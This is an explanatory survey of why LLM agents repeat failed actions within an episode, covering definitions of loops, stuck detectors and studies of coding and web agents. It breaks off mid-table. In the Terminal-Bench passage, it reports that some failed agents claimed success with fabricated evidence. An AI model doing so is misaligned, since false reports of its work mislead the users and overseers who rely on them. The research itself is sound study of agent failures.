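# LLM agents that repeat failed actions within an episode, and whether reflection stops them

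## What counts as repeating a failed action?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a click on a web page. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. Companies and researchers use these agents to repair software, search the web and operate desktop programs.

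Agents often get stuck reissuing a command that has failed and getting the same error, sometimes until they run out of steps. Developers have tried having the model write down what went wrong, keeping a record of failed attempts, interrupting the run from outside, and training the model to avoid loops. Judging these remedies requires a definition of a repeat. This is hard to define because running the same tests twice can be the right thing to do, and a command the agent has never issued before can rest on the same mistake as the last one.

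### A coding run in nine steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a shopping-cart program that ignores discounts. The model itself only produces text. The program around it, the *scaffold* (some authors call it a harness), runs the model's tool calls, decides when to stop, and puts together the *context*, which is everything the model gets to read before a step. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the way almost all scaffolds build the context as

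Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here Cₜ is the context at step t, which contains the instructions, the goal and the record of earlier steps. The action is aₜ, and the *observation* oₜ is whatever the environment returns, such as an error message or a web page. The sign ⊕ means appending. A failed command therefore stays in the context word for word, followed by its error message.

The run goes like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
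|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One test fails |
| 2 | In `cart.py`, replace `return price * qty` with `return price * qty * (1 - discount)` | String not found |
| 3 | The edit of step 2, unchanged | String not found |
| 4 | The edit of step 2, unchanged | String not found |
| 5 | In `cart.py`, replace `price * qty` with `price * qty * (1 - discount)` | String not found |
| 6 | View `cart.py` | The file; the line reads `return price * quantity` |
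| 7 | In `cart.py`, replace `return price * quantity` with `return price * quantity * (1 - discount)` | Edit applied |
| 8 | Run the tests | All tests pass |
| 9 | Run the tests | All tests pass |

The *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations, including any thoughts the model writes between them. The nine steps form one *episode*, a continuous run from start to stop. If someone restored the original files and let the agent start over, that would be a second *trial* at the same task.

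A *reflection* is text in which the model explains a failure and says what to do differently. The scaffold then adds this text to the context. In a good reflection after step 4, the model would write that the search text is not in the file and that the agent should open the file before editing again. If the model instead promised a more careful edit, the reflection would be a poor one, and the agent would go on to step 5.

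### Three levels of repetition

Steps 3 and 4 are the clearest case of repetition because the call and the result are both identical. Step 5 is a *near-duplicate* because it uses the same tool on the same file and gets the same error, but with different search text.

The *strategy-level repeat* underlies both. It is a new action that rests on the same failed diagnosis or plan as an earlier one. In every edit from step 2 to step 5, the agent assumes that the program's variable is named `qty`. It shortens the search text but does nothing that could disprove this assumption until step 6.

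A strategy-level repeat need not resemble the earlier action. Suppose that at step 5 the agent had searched for `price * qty` with `sed`, a command-line program for replacing text. It would be making the same mistake with a new tool, and it would get a new observation because `sed` finishes without an error when it finds nothing to replace. An action can also closely resemble a failed one without repeating it. Step 7 differs from step 2 only in using `quantity` instead of `qty`, but the agent learned that word by opening the file.

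An agent can also repeat an action that succeeded, as in step 9. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents in long tasks, defines an action as redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing that matters to the task, and meets no precondition for a later step. Its classification includes failed retries, such as trying a locked door again without having fetched the key; repeated operations, such as opening a door that is already open; and re-observations, such as gathering a fact the agent already has. In the coding run, steps 3 and 4 are failed retries and step 9 is a re-observation. Strictly, only failed retries repeat a failed action, but most counting rules in use don't separate the three categories.

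Some researchers count only repeats that follow a failure. Gumaan checks whether the model's most probable next output reproduces, token for token, a call that has just failed. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) uses a language model to mark the repetitive actions in a trajectory, with instructions to count an action only if it follows negative feedback from the environment. One example in the instructions is an agent that keeps opening a drawer after learning that it is empty.

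Some repeats are reasonable. Step 8 runs the tests a second time because the code has changed since step 1. *LAMB* lists others: picking up several objects one after another, waiting, mining, and looking around again after an action that changed the surroundings. Polling is harder to classify. An agent that checks whether a slow build server has finished a job may get "pending" five times and "done" the sixth. Four of those calls return only what the agent already knew, but it is still right to keep checking.

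### Rules that look for exact repeats

The most explicit definition comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a paper on training agents out of their loops. They give every step a signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where κ normalises the tool call, so that differences in whitespace or in the order of the arguments do not count. A step is a *looping action* if its signature occurred at any earlier point in the episode. The observation has to match byte for byte. A call that repeats an earlier one but returns something new is an *informative repeat*. The *loop rate* of an agent is the share of its runs that contain at least one looping action.

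In the coding run, steps 3, 4 and 9 are looping actions because steps 3 and 4 repeat the signature of step 2, and step 9 repeats that of step 8. Step 8 makes the same call as step 1 but gets a different answer, so it is the only informative repeat among the four repeated calls. Step 5 has a different signature from every earlier step, so it counts as new.

Under the byte-for-byte condition, a trivial difference in output can make a repeat count as informative. Many test runners, for example, print how long the tests took. If step 9's output included such a line, the step would count as an informative repeat, although the agent learned nothing from it. The loop rate also counts a run with one harmless re-check the same as a run that spends thirty steps on one broken command.

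An agent can get stuck in a loop without seeing an error message. In one example from Chen and colleagues' logs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, got the coordinates 3,0, did some other work, then ran the same search twice more and got 3,0 each time. The search tool was working correctly, but it kept returning the same server because the agent had not marked that server as visited.

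Chen and colleagues look at what the agent reads. The loop ratio of *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their logs, starts from the state of the environment instead. A *cycle* is a stretch of the trajectory from state sᵢ to state sⱼ in which sⱼ is the same state as sᵢ and no state recurs in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A *loop* is a cycle that repeats, action for action, the cycle immediately before it. The loop ratio is then

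LR = Σ (j − i) / total number of actions

with the sum running over all loops. The first pass through a cycle costs nothing, since an agent may well return to an earlier state in order to try another path from there.

The loop ratio of the coding run depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the files on disk, steps 1 to 6 leave it unchanged, so each is a cycle of length one, but only steps 3 and 4 repeat the cycle just before them. Step 7 changes the files, step 8 is a new cycle, and step 9 repeats it, so the loop ratio is 3/9. If the state is the last observation the agent received, the ratio drops to 1/9. Step 2 then changes the state from "one test fails" to "string not found", so step 3 is the first pass through a cycle and only step 4 repeats it. Step 9 also becomes a first pass. *TIDE* identifies states by exact text in its text environments. For desktop and phone agents,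 it compares screenshots using an image model and treats two as the same state if their similarity is above 0.999. Loop ratios from different kinds of environment are therefore not quite comparable.

*TIDE* and Chen and colleagues also disagree about how far apart two occurrences of an action can be and still count as repetition. The agent did other work before it repeated the server search. Chen and colleagues count the second search as a looping action, but a rule that requires back-to-back repetition would count only the third.

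A *stuck detector* is a rule or model that flags a run as repeating itself without progress. Because it works while the agent is still running, a false alarm can end a run that would have succeeded, so designers tend to require more evidence before it flags one. OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default. According to its documentation page, *Agent Stuck Detector*, it flags a run when the same action has produced the same observation four times in a row. Other rules cover an agent that only talks to itself, two alternating action-observation pairs, and repeated errors about an overfull context. The four-in-a-row rule never fires in the coding run because the agent makes the identical edit only three times.

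Another OpenHands rule fires when the same action ends in an error three times, so it might fire on steps 2 to 4. In an older version of the OpenHands source code, however, the rule applies only if the scaffold has recorded the results as error events, with an exception for certain Python syntax errors. It would not fire if an edit tool returned "string not found" as ordinary output.

OpenHands counts two actions as the same only if the tool, the content and the accompanying thought all match. This matters for any remedy that works through words, because an agent that repeats a failing command but rewords its thought each time is not counted as repeating an action. The older source code made an exception for file edits, ignoring the thought and comparing the first three lines of the edit. For shell commands, it compared results by command and exit code and ignored the printed text, so an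 agent polling a server could look stuck even while the answers were changing.

Other detectors differ mainly in how many repeats they tolerate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags three or more consecutive turns that call the same tool with the same arguments, whatever the tool returns, so it would flag step 4. In that paper's tests, two models labelled only Model E and Model F met this condition in 28.9% and 12.4% of their samples, respectively. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts repeated state-action pairs, whether or not they are consecutive, and ignores the first two executions of each pair. With the files as the state, it too would flag only step 4. Reflexion, a reflection method from 2023, also uses a count of identical action-response pairs as one of its triggers.

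None of these rules flags step 5. They compare strings, and the string has changed.

### Which repeats go with failure

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of loosening the match by measuring four broader signatures alongside their own on the same runs. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into environments that an agent works through by calling functions. The figures below are for runs in which the agent kept its full history.

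| Signature | What it counts | Share of actions | Odds ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loop | Identical call, identical observation | 6.6% | 1.62 |
| Informative repeat | Identical call, different observation | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Near-duplicate | Same tool with different arguments, and either an identical observation or only a small change in the arguments | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Redundant observation | An observation already in the context word for word, from a different action | 21.1% | 0.69 |
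| Argument thrash | Arguments that alternate A–B–A within three calls | 0.4% | 3.10 |

The odds of failure are the number of failed runs divided by the number of successful ones. The odds ratio compares these odds between runs that show the signature and runs that do not. The odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for runs with an exact loop as for runs without one, but about a third lower for runs with a near-duplicate than for runs without one.

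The breadth of the near-duplicate signature explains this result. It matches nearly half of the agent's actions and appears at least once in 75.7% of the tasks. An agent produces near-duplicates when it queries one grid cell after another, and also when it corrects a wrong argument. Because a small edit to the arguments is enough for a match, the signature covers the wasted step 5 in the coding run and very likely also step 7, which was the repair. Chen and colleagues conclude that near-duplicates behave like ordinary probing, and they keep to the exact definition. Their second reason is that exact loops rise from 6.6% to 24.8% of actions when the scaffold compresses the context by replacing older steps with a summary, while the per-action rates of the broader signatures stay between 0.73 and 1.21 times their previous values.

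The table doesn't fully support this conclusion. Informative repeats, which the exact rule deliberately excludes, are more strongly associated with failure than exact loops are. With the full history, they are also more common, making up about 57% of all repeated calls. A new observation evidently does not guarantee progress. For example, an agent can rerun its tests after every bad edit and get a different error each time. Argument thrash has the highest ratio, but that ratio is uncertain because argument thrash occurs in only 3.3% of tasks.

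These are also all correlations from one small model in one environment. Hard tasks may well cause both the repetition and the failure. An agent that gives up after two calls has no time to produce near-duplicates and usually fails the task, which alone would push the ratio for near-duplicates below one.

A detector that finds an exact repeat has reason to check the run more closely, but not much reason to stop it, because the agent may still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* found repeated steps in 44 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 14 of those 44 tasks succeeded anyway. Fewer tasks with repeated steps succeeded in its two other environments, 3 of 64 and 7 of 51. The paper therefore treats repetition as a signal that the agent could use help. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, the documentation of a commercial detector, describes how developers can define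 what counts as "the same" call for a given tool and make the detector more lenient with tools that repeat harmlessly. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the working habits of coding agents, counts a duplicate step as a defect only if no exemption applies, and it exempts intended reruns of a validation. Measured against human labels for the same 200 trajectories, its duplicate-step detector had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.85, so about one alarm in seven was false and it missed about the same share of real cases.

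Near-duplicates are still usable if the rule requires both the call and the result to be nearly the same. Chen and colleagues accept either. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on making tool use more efficient, requires both and measures them with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together. The arguments must score at least 0.8 and the returned text at least 0.9 against some earlier return. When split at spaces, the arguments of steps 2 and 5 share seven of their eight distinct tokens, which gives 0.875, and the error messages are identical, so step 5 counts as a repeat. Step 7 does not, because its result, "edit applied", is nothing like the earlier errors.

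*CARE-PO* used a language-model judge to label 7,964 calls, of which the criterion flagged 1,307. The judge considered 96.9% of the flagged calls blind retries, meaning calls that fetch an observation the agent already has. This result supports the strict version, but it measures precision and doesn't show how many blind retries the criterion missed.

Text similarity misses the `sed` command because both the call and the result are new. Some detectors catch a little more by looking at stretches of behaviour. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses, among other methods, the matrix profile, a time-series technique that finds windows resembling one another. It then warns the agent that its actions "are not necessarily identical" but may amount to repeated investigation or editing without enough progress. An agent that had tried five ways of replacing a line that does not exist might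 trigger this warning, but one that had tried two probably would not.

Recognising that two different actions rest on the same mistaken belief takes interpretation, usually by a second language model. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* uses a judge to count actions that are "functionally equivalent" to an earlier one, which would cover the `sed` command. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flags thoughts that restate the same plan, rather than repeated actions. The taxonomy in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a step loop as the repetition of earlier steps "without justification", and a language model decides whether the repetition was justified.

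Such judgements are much less dependable than string matching. Bi and colleagues gave language models whole trajectories and asked what caused the failure. The best model, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. Their own system converts the trajectory into a structured graph, then checks for one kind of failure at a time. Its accuracy ranged from 28.38% to 54.13% on a dataset of deliberately injected failures. These scores cover ten kinds of failure, including loops, which may be among the easier ones to spot.

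## How often do software-engineering agents repeat failed commands and edits?

Coding agents rarely take exactly the same action twice in a row, but after a run goes wrong, they often stick with the approach that failed. No single rate measures both behaviors. Researchers have used different methods to count failed edits, identical actions and mistaken diagnoses, and most of the runs they studied used models released in 2025 or earlier.

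### Failed edits in a row

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (*SWE-agent*, 2024) built the SWE-agent scaffold and ran it with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A task counts as solved if the project's tests pass after the agent's changes. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the tasks, the best result at the time.

The agent sees a file through a window of 100 numbered lines. To edit the file, it specifies the first and last lines to replace and the new text. The editor then runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as a missing bracket or wrong indentation. If the linter finds a serious error, the editor discards the edit, which Yang and colleagues call a failed edit. The agent then gets the error message, a snippet of the file before and after the attempted change, and a request to try again.

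Of the 2,294 runs, 1,185 (51.7%) contained at least one failed edit. Those runs had a median of three failed edits and a maximum of 33. Of the 286 runs that solved their task, 113 (39.5%, misprinted in the paper as 31.5%) had at least one failed edit, and one had 26.

Yang and colleagues found that an agent attempting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting it accepted. After one failure the chance was 57.2%, and it kept falling with each further failure.

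| | Series that ended in a successful edit | Series that ended in some other action |
|---|---|---|
| All runs: number of series | 810 | 555 |
| All runs: average failed edits per series | 2.2 | 5.59 |
| Solved tasks: number of series | 104 | 31 |
| Solved tasks: average failed edits per series | 2.03 | 4.22 |

The paper calls the series in the right-hand column unsuccessful recoveries, meaning only that the next action was not an edit. In the shopping-cart run, the agent made four bad edits and then opened the file, which counts as an unsuccessful recovery even though it led to the repair. The 555 series therefore include cases where the agent sensibly stopped to look as well as cases where it gave up. On average, the agents still made between five and six failed attempts before doing anything else.

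Easy edits tend to succeed on the first or second try, so the edits that have already failed three times are mostly difficult ones. The odds of success would therefore fall even if no agent ever got stuck, so we can't conclude from the falling odds that one failure makes the next more likely.

Yang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 unsolved runs into nine kinds of failure. It put 23.4% of them in a category for agents that kept making failing edits without recovering. In another 52.0%, it judged the fix wrong or too narrow. These shares are rough, because the researchers checked the labels by hand on only 15 runs and agreed with 87% of them.

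The edit loops occurred even though a tip in the prompt warned that "A command that did not work once will not work the second time" unless the agent modifies it. Yang and colleagues wrote such tips after watching agents fail during development, and they report that the tips made the targeted mistakes less frequent. But this tip only rules out exact repeats, so an agent that shifts the indentation by one space on each attempt is still following it.

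Many later scaffolds edit files by replacing one string with another, as in the shopping-cart run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how such edits fail in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They collected 4,000 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands, each paired with four models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They inspected a 15% sample by hand for wasteful patterns, wrote rules to detect those patterns, and searched all 4,000 runs automatically. Five of the patterns concern editing.

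| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| UnresolvedRetry | Several edits to the same file fail in a row, and no later edit succeeds |
| StrNotFound | The text to be replaced is not in the file |
| NoEffectEdit | The old text and the new text are identical |
| AmbiguousTarget | The text to be replaced occurs in several places |
| EditReversion | The agent undoes an earlier edit that had gone through |

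Steps 2 to 5 of the shopping-cart run are all StrNotFound cases. They do not count as an UnresolvedRetry because the edit in step 7 succeeds.

The most extreme UnresolvedRetry that Liu and colleagues describe came from SWE-agent running Devstral Small, a small open-weight coding model. The agent tried 183 string replacements on one file, `utils.py`, all of which failed, and stopped only when it reached the $2-per-task cost limit. On another task, the same scaffold and model repeated a failed edit twice, reopened the file, edited a different block and solved the problem. Two or three repeats are evidently too few to distinguish a run that will recover from one that will stay stuck.

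Liu and colleagues found the editing patterns, especially StrNotFound and EditReversion, more often in unsolved runs than in solved ones. Claude Sonnet 4, which solved the most tasks of the four models, had fewer editing failures than the weaker models but more of the code-search patterns, which include reopening the same file and scrolling over lines it had already seen. Liu and colleagues think this is because it explores more before settling on a solution. Some of that exploration is wasted, but some probably helps to find the bug, so a high count of repeated views is poor evidence that a strong model is stuck.

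### Identical actions in a row

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) read 120 runs, 40 each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, and labeled how each action related to the one before it. An action counted as a repetition if it did the same thing as the previous action with the same parameters, such as running a test again without changing the code. The figures below give repetitions as a share of all pairs of consecutive actions.

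| Agent | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs than in solved ones, but the differences between agents were just as large. RepairAgent repeated itself more in its solved runs than OpenHands did in its failed ones. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, but the scaffolds also differ, so the table doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold is responsible.

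The figures for solved runs are based on very little data, since each agent had only about ten. AutoCodeRover takes about six steps per run, so its 0% comes from roughly 50 pairs of actions. The 0.5% for OpenHands amounts to one or two repetitions. The method also misses any repeat where the agent does something else in between, like the second server search in Chen and colleagues' example. Their 6.6% for exact loops includes such delayed repeats, but it came from a small model on a different kind of task.

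Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled the agents' thoughts. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 9.8% of thoughts repeated the previous thought without adding anything, compared with 5.2% in solved runs. Typically the agent wrote that the last fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without explaining why the fix had failed. The result of an action had no visible influence on the next action in 6.5% of cases in failed runs, compared with 0.9% in solved runs.

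Counting kinds of action instead of exact repeats shows a similar tendency. RepairAgent's solved runs alternated between proposing a fix and reading or explaining code, while its failed runs more often contained several proposed fixes in a row. This pattern isn't in the table because the fixes may all have been different.

### What agents do after a run has gone wrong

Someone has to read and judge the runs to find agents that change their commands but keep their approach. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as setting access rights on a shared directory. A run passes only if the system's final state satisfies the task's tests.

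The runs paired three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models. Three were proprietary (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four were open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 combinations. After they removed some broken runs, 610 successful and 1,184 failed ones remained.

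For each failed run, the annotators marked three steps:

- The *decisive error* is the mistake that determined the eventual failure. The median was step 7.
- *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent made no correct recovery. The median was step 12.
- The *first observable sign* is the earliest output that showed something was wrong. The median was step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so much of a typical failed run came after lock-in. The annotators classified this part of each run by what the agent mostly did and whether it recognised that something was wrong.

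| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

"Wasted" here means every step after lock-in. The 15% of runs in which the agent kept repeating the same approach include any run where it continued with essentially the same unsuccessful strategy, even if its commands differed. An agent that repairs the wrong problem notices the failure and tries different repairs, but all of them rest on the same wrong diagnosis. Both groups meet the definition of a strategy-level repeat, and together they make up 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps.

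A detector that compares strings would probably catch some of the first group and very little of the second, which wastes more steps.

#### False premises

Zhao and colleagues also classified the cause of each decisive error. The most common, at 30.7%, was a *false premise*, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the system. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement for 14.9%. Only 4.1% came from continuing despite evidence against an assumption. Ignoring evidence therefore rarely causes the decisive error, although it may well keep the agent from correcting that error afterwards.

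In one of their examples, a false premise led an agent running Gemini to repeat itself. The agent had to create the directory `/srv/shared` and set access rights on it. It began its first command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The error meant only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

Its second command, `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, returned the same error. In a Unix shell, `&&` runs the second part only if the first succeeds, so the directory existed by then and the agent had permission to create it. It still moved to a temporary directory, used `sudo` again and got the same error. In its next thought, it said it would work without `sudo`, but its next command, as the paper prints it, was identical to the previous one and contained `sudo` three times.

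The agent then built everything in its home directory. Its final check showed the correct access rights, but on a directory in the wrong place. Only one of these steps exactly repeated a failed command, but the agent relied on the same false premise throughout the run. In one of its thoughts, it said it would try a new strategy, but its next action was unchanged.

A false premise doesn't always produce errors that the agent could react to. In another run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong directory and didn't see an error until step 23. No rule for repeated actions would have flagged this run, because the agent wasn't repeating itself.

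#### Responding to error signals

Errors were also common in successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. Visible error signals were about equally frequent in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

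Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible. The difference between 92% and 37% probably overstates this effect. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. The first visible sign also tended to come after lock-in, so many agents had no signal while a response could still count.

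#### How far to trust the labels

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two human annotators then independently read the whole run and checked the draft, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.78 and 0.94. Both annotators started from the same draft, so the scores may partly reflect a shared tendency to accept the model's labels.

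A larger problem is that the annotators knew how each run ended. Lock-in means only that no correct recovery followed, and Zhao and colleagues say that recovery may still have been possible. If an agent repeats itself until the end of the run, the annotators will mark an early lock-in, even if opening one file would have let it recover.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could detect lock-in without seeing how a run ended. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, half of which failed, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of lock-in. When the model answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It almost never reported lock-in before it had happened.

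Zhao and colleagues may also have missed some repetition because they left out 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs, which ended abnormally or never finished. They attribute most of these to technical faults but acknowledge that excluding runs that timed out could bias the results. The excluded runs would include any in which an agent was stuck in a loop until time ran out.

### Newer models

All seven models in the Terminal-Bench study date from 2025, and the rates could be quite different for the models of late 2026. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some from 2026, on 281 tasks taken from employees' real sessions with OpenClaw, an agent platform. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 65.0%. Each model therefore failed about a third of the tasks, but these scores don't measure how many of the failures involved repetition.

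Only 2.4% of the runs were still affected by the ten-minute time limit, so few agents can have looped until time ran out. This is weak evidence of how often agents repeat themselves, because the test also limited the number of turns, and an agent may repeat itself for a while and then give up or claim success.

Agents have probably become less likely to repeat malformed edits as models have improved. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two SWE-agent runs on a task that needs a one-line change. With GPT-4, the agent kept editing the right file but produced 28 syntax errors and failed. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it took almost the same number of steps but made one clean edit and solved the task.

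There is less reason to expect the same improvement for wrong diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues group false premises with other errors in which the agent misused available information. This group was the largest cause of failure in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. It accounted for 49% to 63% of GPT-5's failures, depending on the scaffold.

### Does repetition cause failure?

Most of the evidence so far is a correlation between repetition and failure, which has two possible explanations. Repetition could cause failure by using up a run's remaining steps or money, or it could be a by-product of hard tasks that agents would fail anyway. Bouzenia and Pradel state that their results do not establish a cause.

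Liu and colleagues found that agents' runs tend to be longer, and to return to earlier actions more often, on tasks that take human programmers longer. But difficulty doesn't explain everything. With Devstral on SWE-agent, the most common pattern on easy tasks was two rounds of patching and testing in unsolved runs, compared with one in solved runs. On medium tasks, it was three rounds in unsolved runs and two in solved runs. These categories are broad, though, so tasks within each may still differ in difficulty.

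Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, measuring the length of runs rather than repetition. Whether failed runs were longer depended on the comparison. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs.

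The second comparison removes the effect of task difficulty but brings in differences between agents. Strong agents tend to spend more steps on reading and testing, which makes their successful runs long. Repetition may not show the same reversal, since a run can be long without being repetitive. Still, the result means that a simple comparison of failed and successful runs is weak evidence about either run length or repetition.

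Model weakness is another possible common cause. Difficulty can't fully explain GPT-4's 28 syntax errors in the one-line task above, because only three of the 19 agents failed that task. GPT-4 may have failed because it kept making bad edits, or it may have been unable to write the fix at all.

Running out of budget can explain only some failures. In Yang and colleagues' runs with GPT-4 Turbo, about two-thirds of the unsolved runs ended when the agent submitted its work with money left in its budget. Those agents could still have tried something else, though repetition could have harmed them in other ways, for instance by filling the context with failed attempts.

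An experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to a causal test. They had noticed that agents often edited the same code repeatedly after introducing a syntax error, and their editor included a linter to prevent this. When they removed the linter and kept the rest of the editor the same, malformed edits went into the file, and the share of solved tasks on a 300-task subset fell from 18.0% to 15.0%. Six runs with the linter had all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Some edit loops therefore probably turn solvable tasks into failures. However, the linter also gives the agent better error messages and protects the file from damage, so the drop can't be attributed to repetition alone.

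For strategy-level repeats, the wrong belief behind them is a more plausible cause of failure than the repetition itself. Stopping the Gemini agent from reusing `sudo` would have saved a few steps, but the agent would still have believed that it had no access to `/srv`. Repetition matters in such a run mainly because the agent could have used those steps to check the belief and perhaps correct it.

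Whether an agent gets into a loop or a similar problem also depends partly on chance. Liu and colleagues took 153 SWE-agent runs with problems such as loops or skipped testing and ran the same tasks three more times with the same model. In 86 cases, the problems came back in at least two of the three new runs. In the other 67, they came back in at most one, so neither the task nor the model had made them inevitable. Liu and colleagues used the 86 persistent cases to try out a monitor that interrupts the agent during the run, which tests more directly whether breaking a loop changes the result.

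## How often do web and computer-use agents get stuck on one action?

A failed shell command usually prints an error, but a click in the wrong place on a web page may change nothing. How often agents get stuck repeating an action depends heavily on the model and on how researchers count repetition. Human experts saw unproductive repetition in about half of the runs by four models from late 2024 and early 2025. Under a much stricter definition, the strongest models of 2025 hardly looped in a simulated web shop.

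### What the agent sees after a click that does nothing

A web agent can receive a page as a screenshot, text, or both. The text is usually the *accessibility tree*, a list of the page's headings, links, buttons and other elements. In many scaffolds each element has a number, and the agent acts by writing a command such as `click('1492')`. A program then performs the click in a browser and returns the updated page.

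*Computer-use agents* operate whole desktops in a similar way. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads the instruction, the current screenshot and a few earlier screenshots with its own responses, then writes an action such as a click at certain coordinates. The loop continues until the agent declares the task done or runs out of steps.

When a web agent clicks a disabled "Submit" button, the page stays the same, so the next screenshot and accessibility tree match the previous ones. The only new information is the click's entry in the agent's history. If the scaffold keeps no history, the whole input is identical, and a model that always picks its most probable output will click again. A short history helps only a little. Lee and Choi's agents normally keep the last four steps, so after four identical clicks their history contains only those clicks.

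Some scaffolds add a warning. In *OpenWebVoyager* (2024), an agent whose action can't be executed gets a message that includes the words "Please double-check if you have selected the correct element". The message probably wouldn't help with the disabled button, because the browser can carry out the click even though it has no effect.

### Early records

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the first large comparison of language-model agents, ran 27 models on eight kinds of task and sorted the runs by how they ended. Its category "Task Limit Exceeded" covers agents that used up their turns and agents that began to repeat their output for many turns. This was the main reason for unfinished tasks, and it accounted for 27.8% of web-shopping runs and 35.0% of web-browsing runs. Across all eight tasks, it accounted for 24.9% of runs with commercial models and 36.9% of runs with open ones.

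These figures aren't repetition rates, because an agent can run out of turns by being slow, and it can also repeat itself for a while and then end the run another way.

One of the logs does show a clear loop. An agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop in a simulated home. It opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The reply was "The cabinet 1 is closed", apparently because the agent was still standing at cabinet 1. The agent apologised for the confusion, then examined cabinet 1 instead of walking to cabinet 2, opened it and found the cloth again. It opened cabinet 1 five times, and wrote each time it closed the cabinet that it would look elsewhere.

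Fourteen of the agent's first 20 actions were looping actions by Chen and colleagues' definition. But the agent went through its commands in a fixed order, so a detector that looks for the same command twice in a row would have found nothing until action 20. GPT-4 also failed to find the soap at first on this task, but it then checked the countertop, where the soap was.

*WebVoyager* (2024), a study of agents on live websites, lists "Navigation Stuck" as one of four error types. In its example, an agent on a recipe site had to scroll down several times to find the ingredients and got confused while scrolling. The models in these early studies are outdated, so the rates the studies report are a poor guide to current agents.

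### How often human experts see repetition

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 web trajectories from agents that used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. For each trajectory, the experts judged whether the agent had looped through actions "that did not make progress towards the goal". Repeatedly clicking a disabled button would count as looping.

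The shares below are for the 1,106 trajectories in the test set. They are calculated from the accuracy figures Lù and colleagues published for automatic judges, which match only one set of whole-number counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Runs with repetition | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
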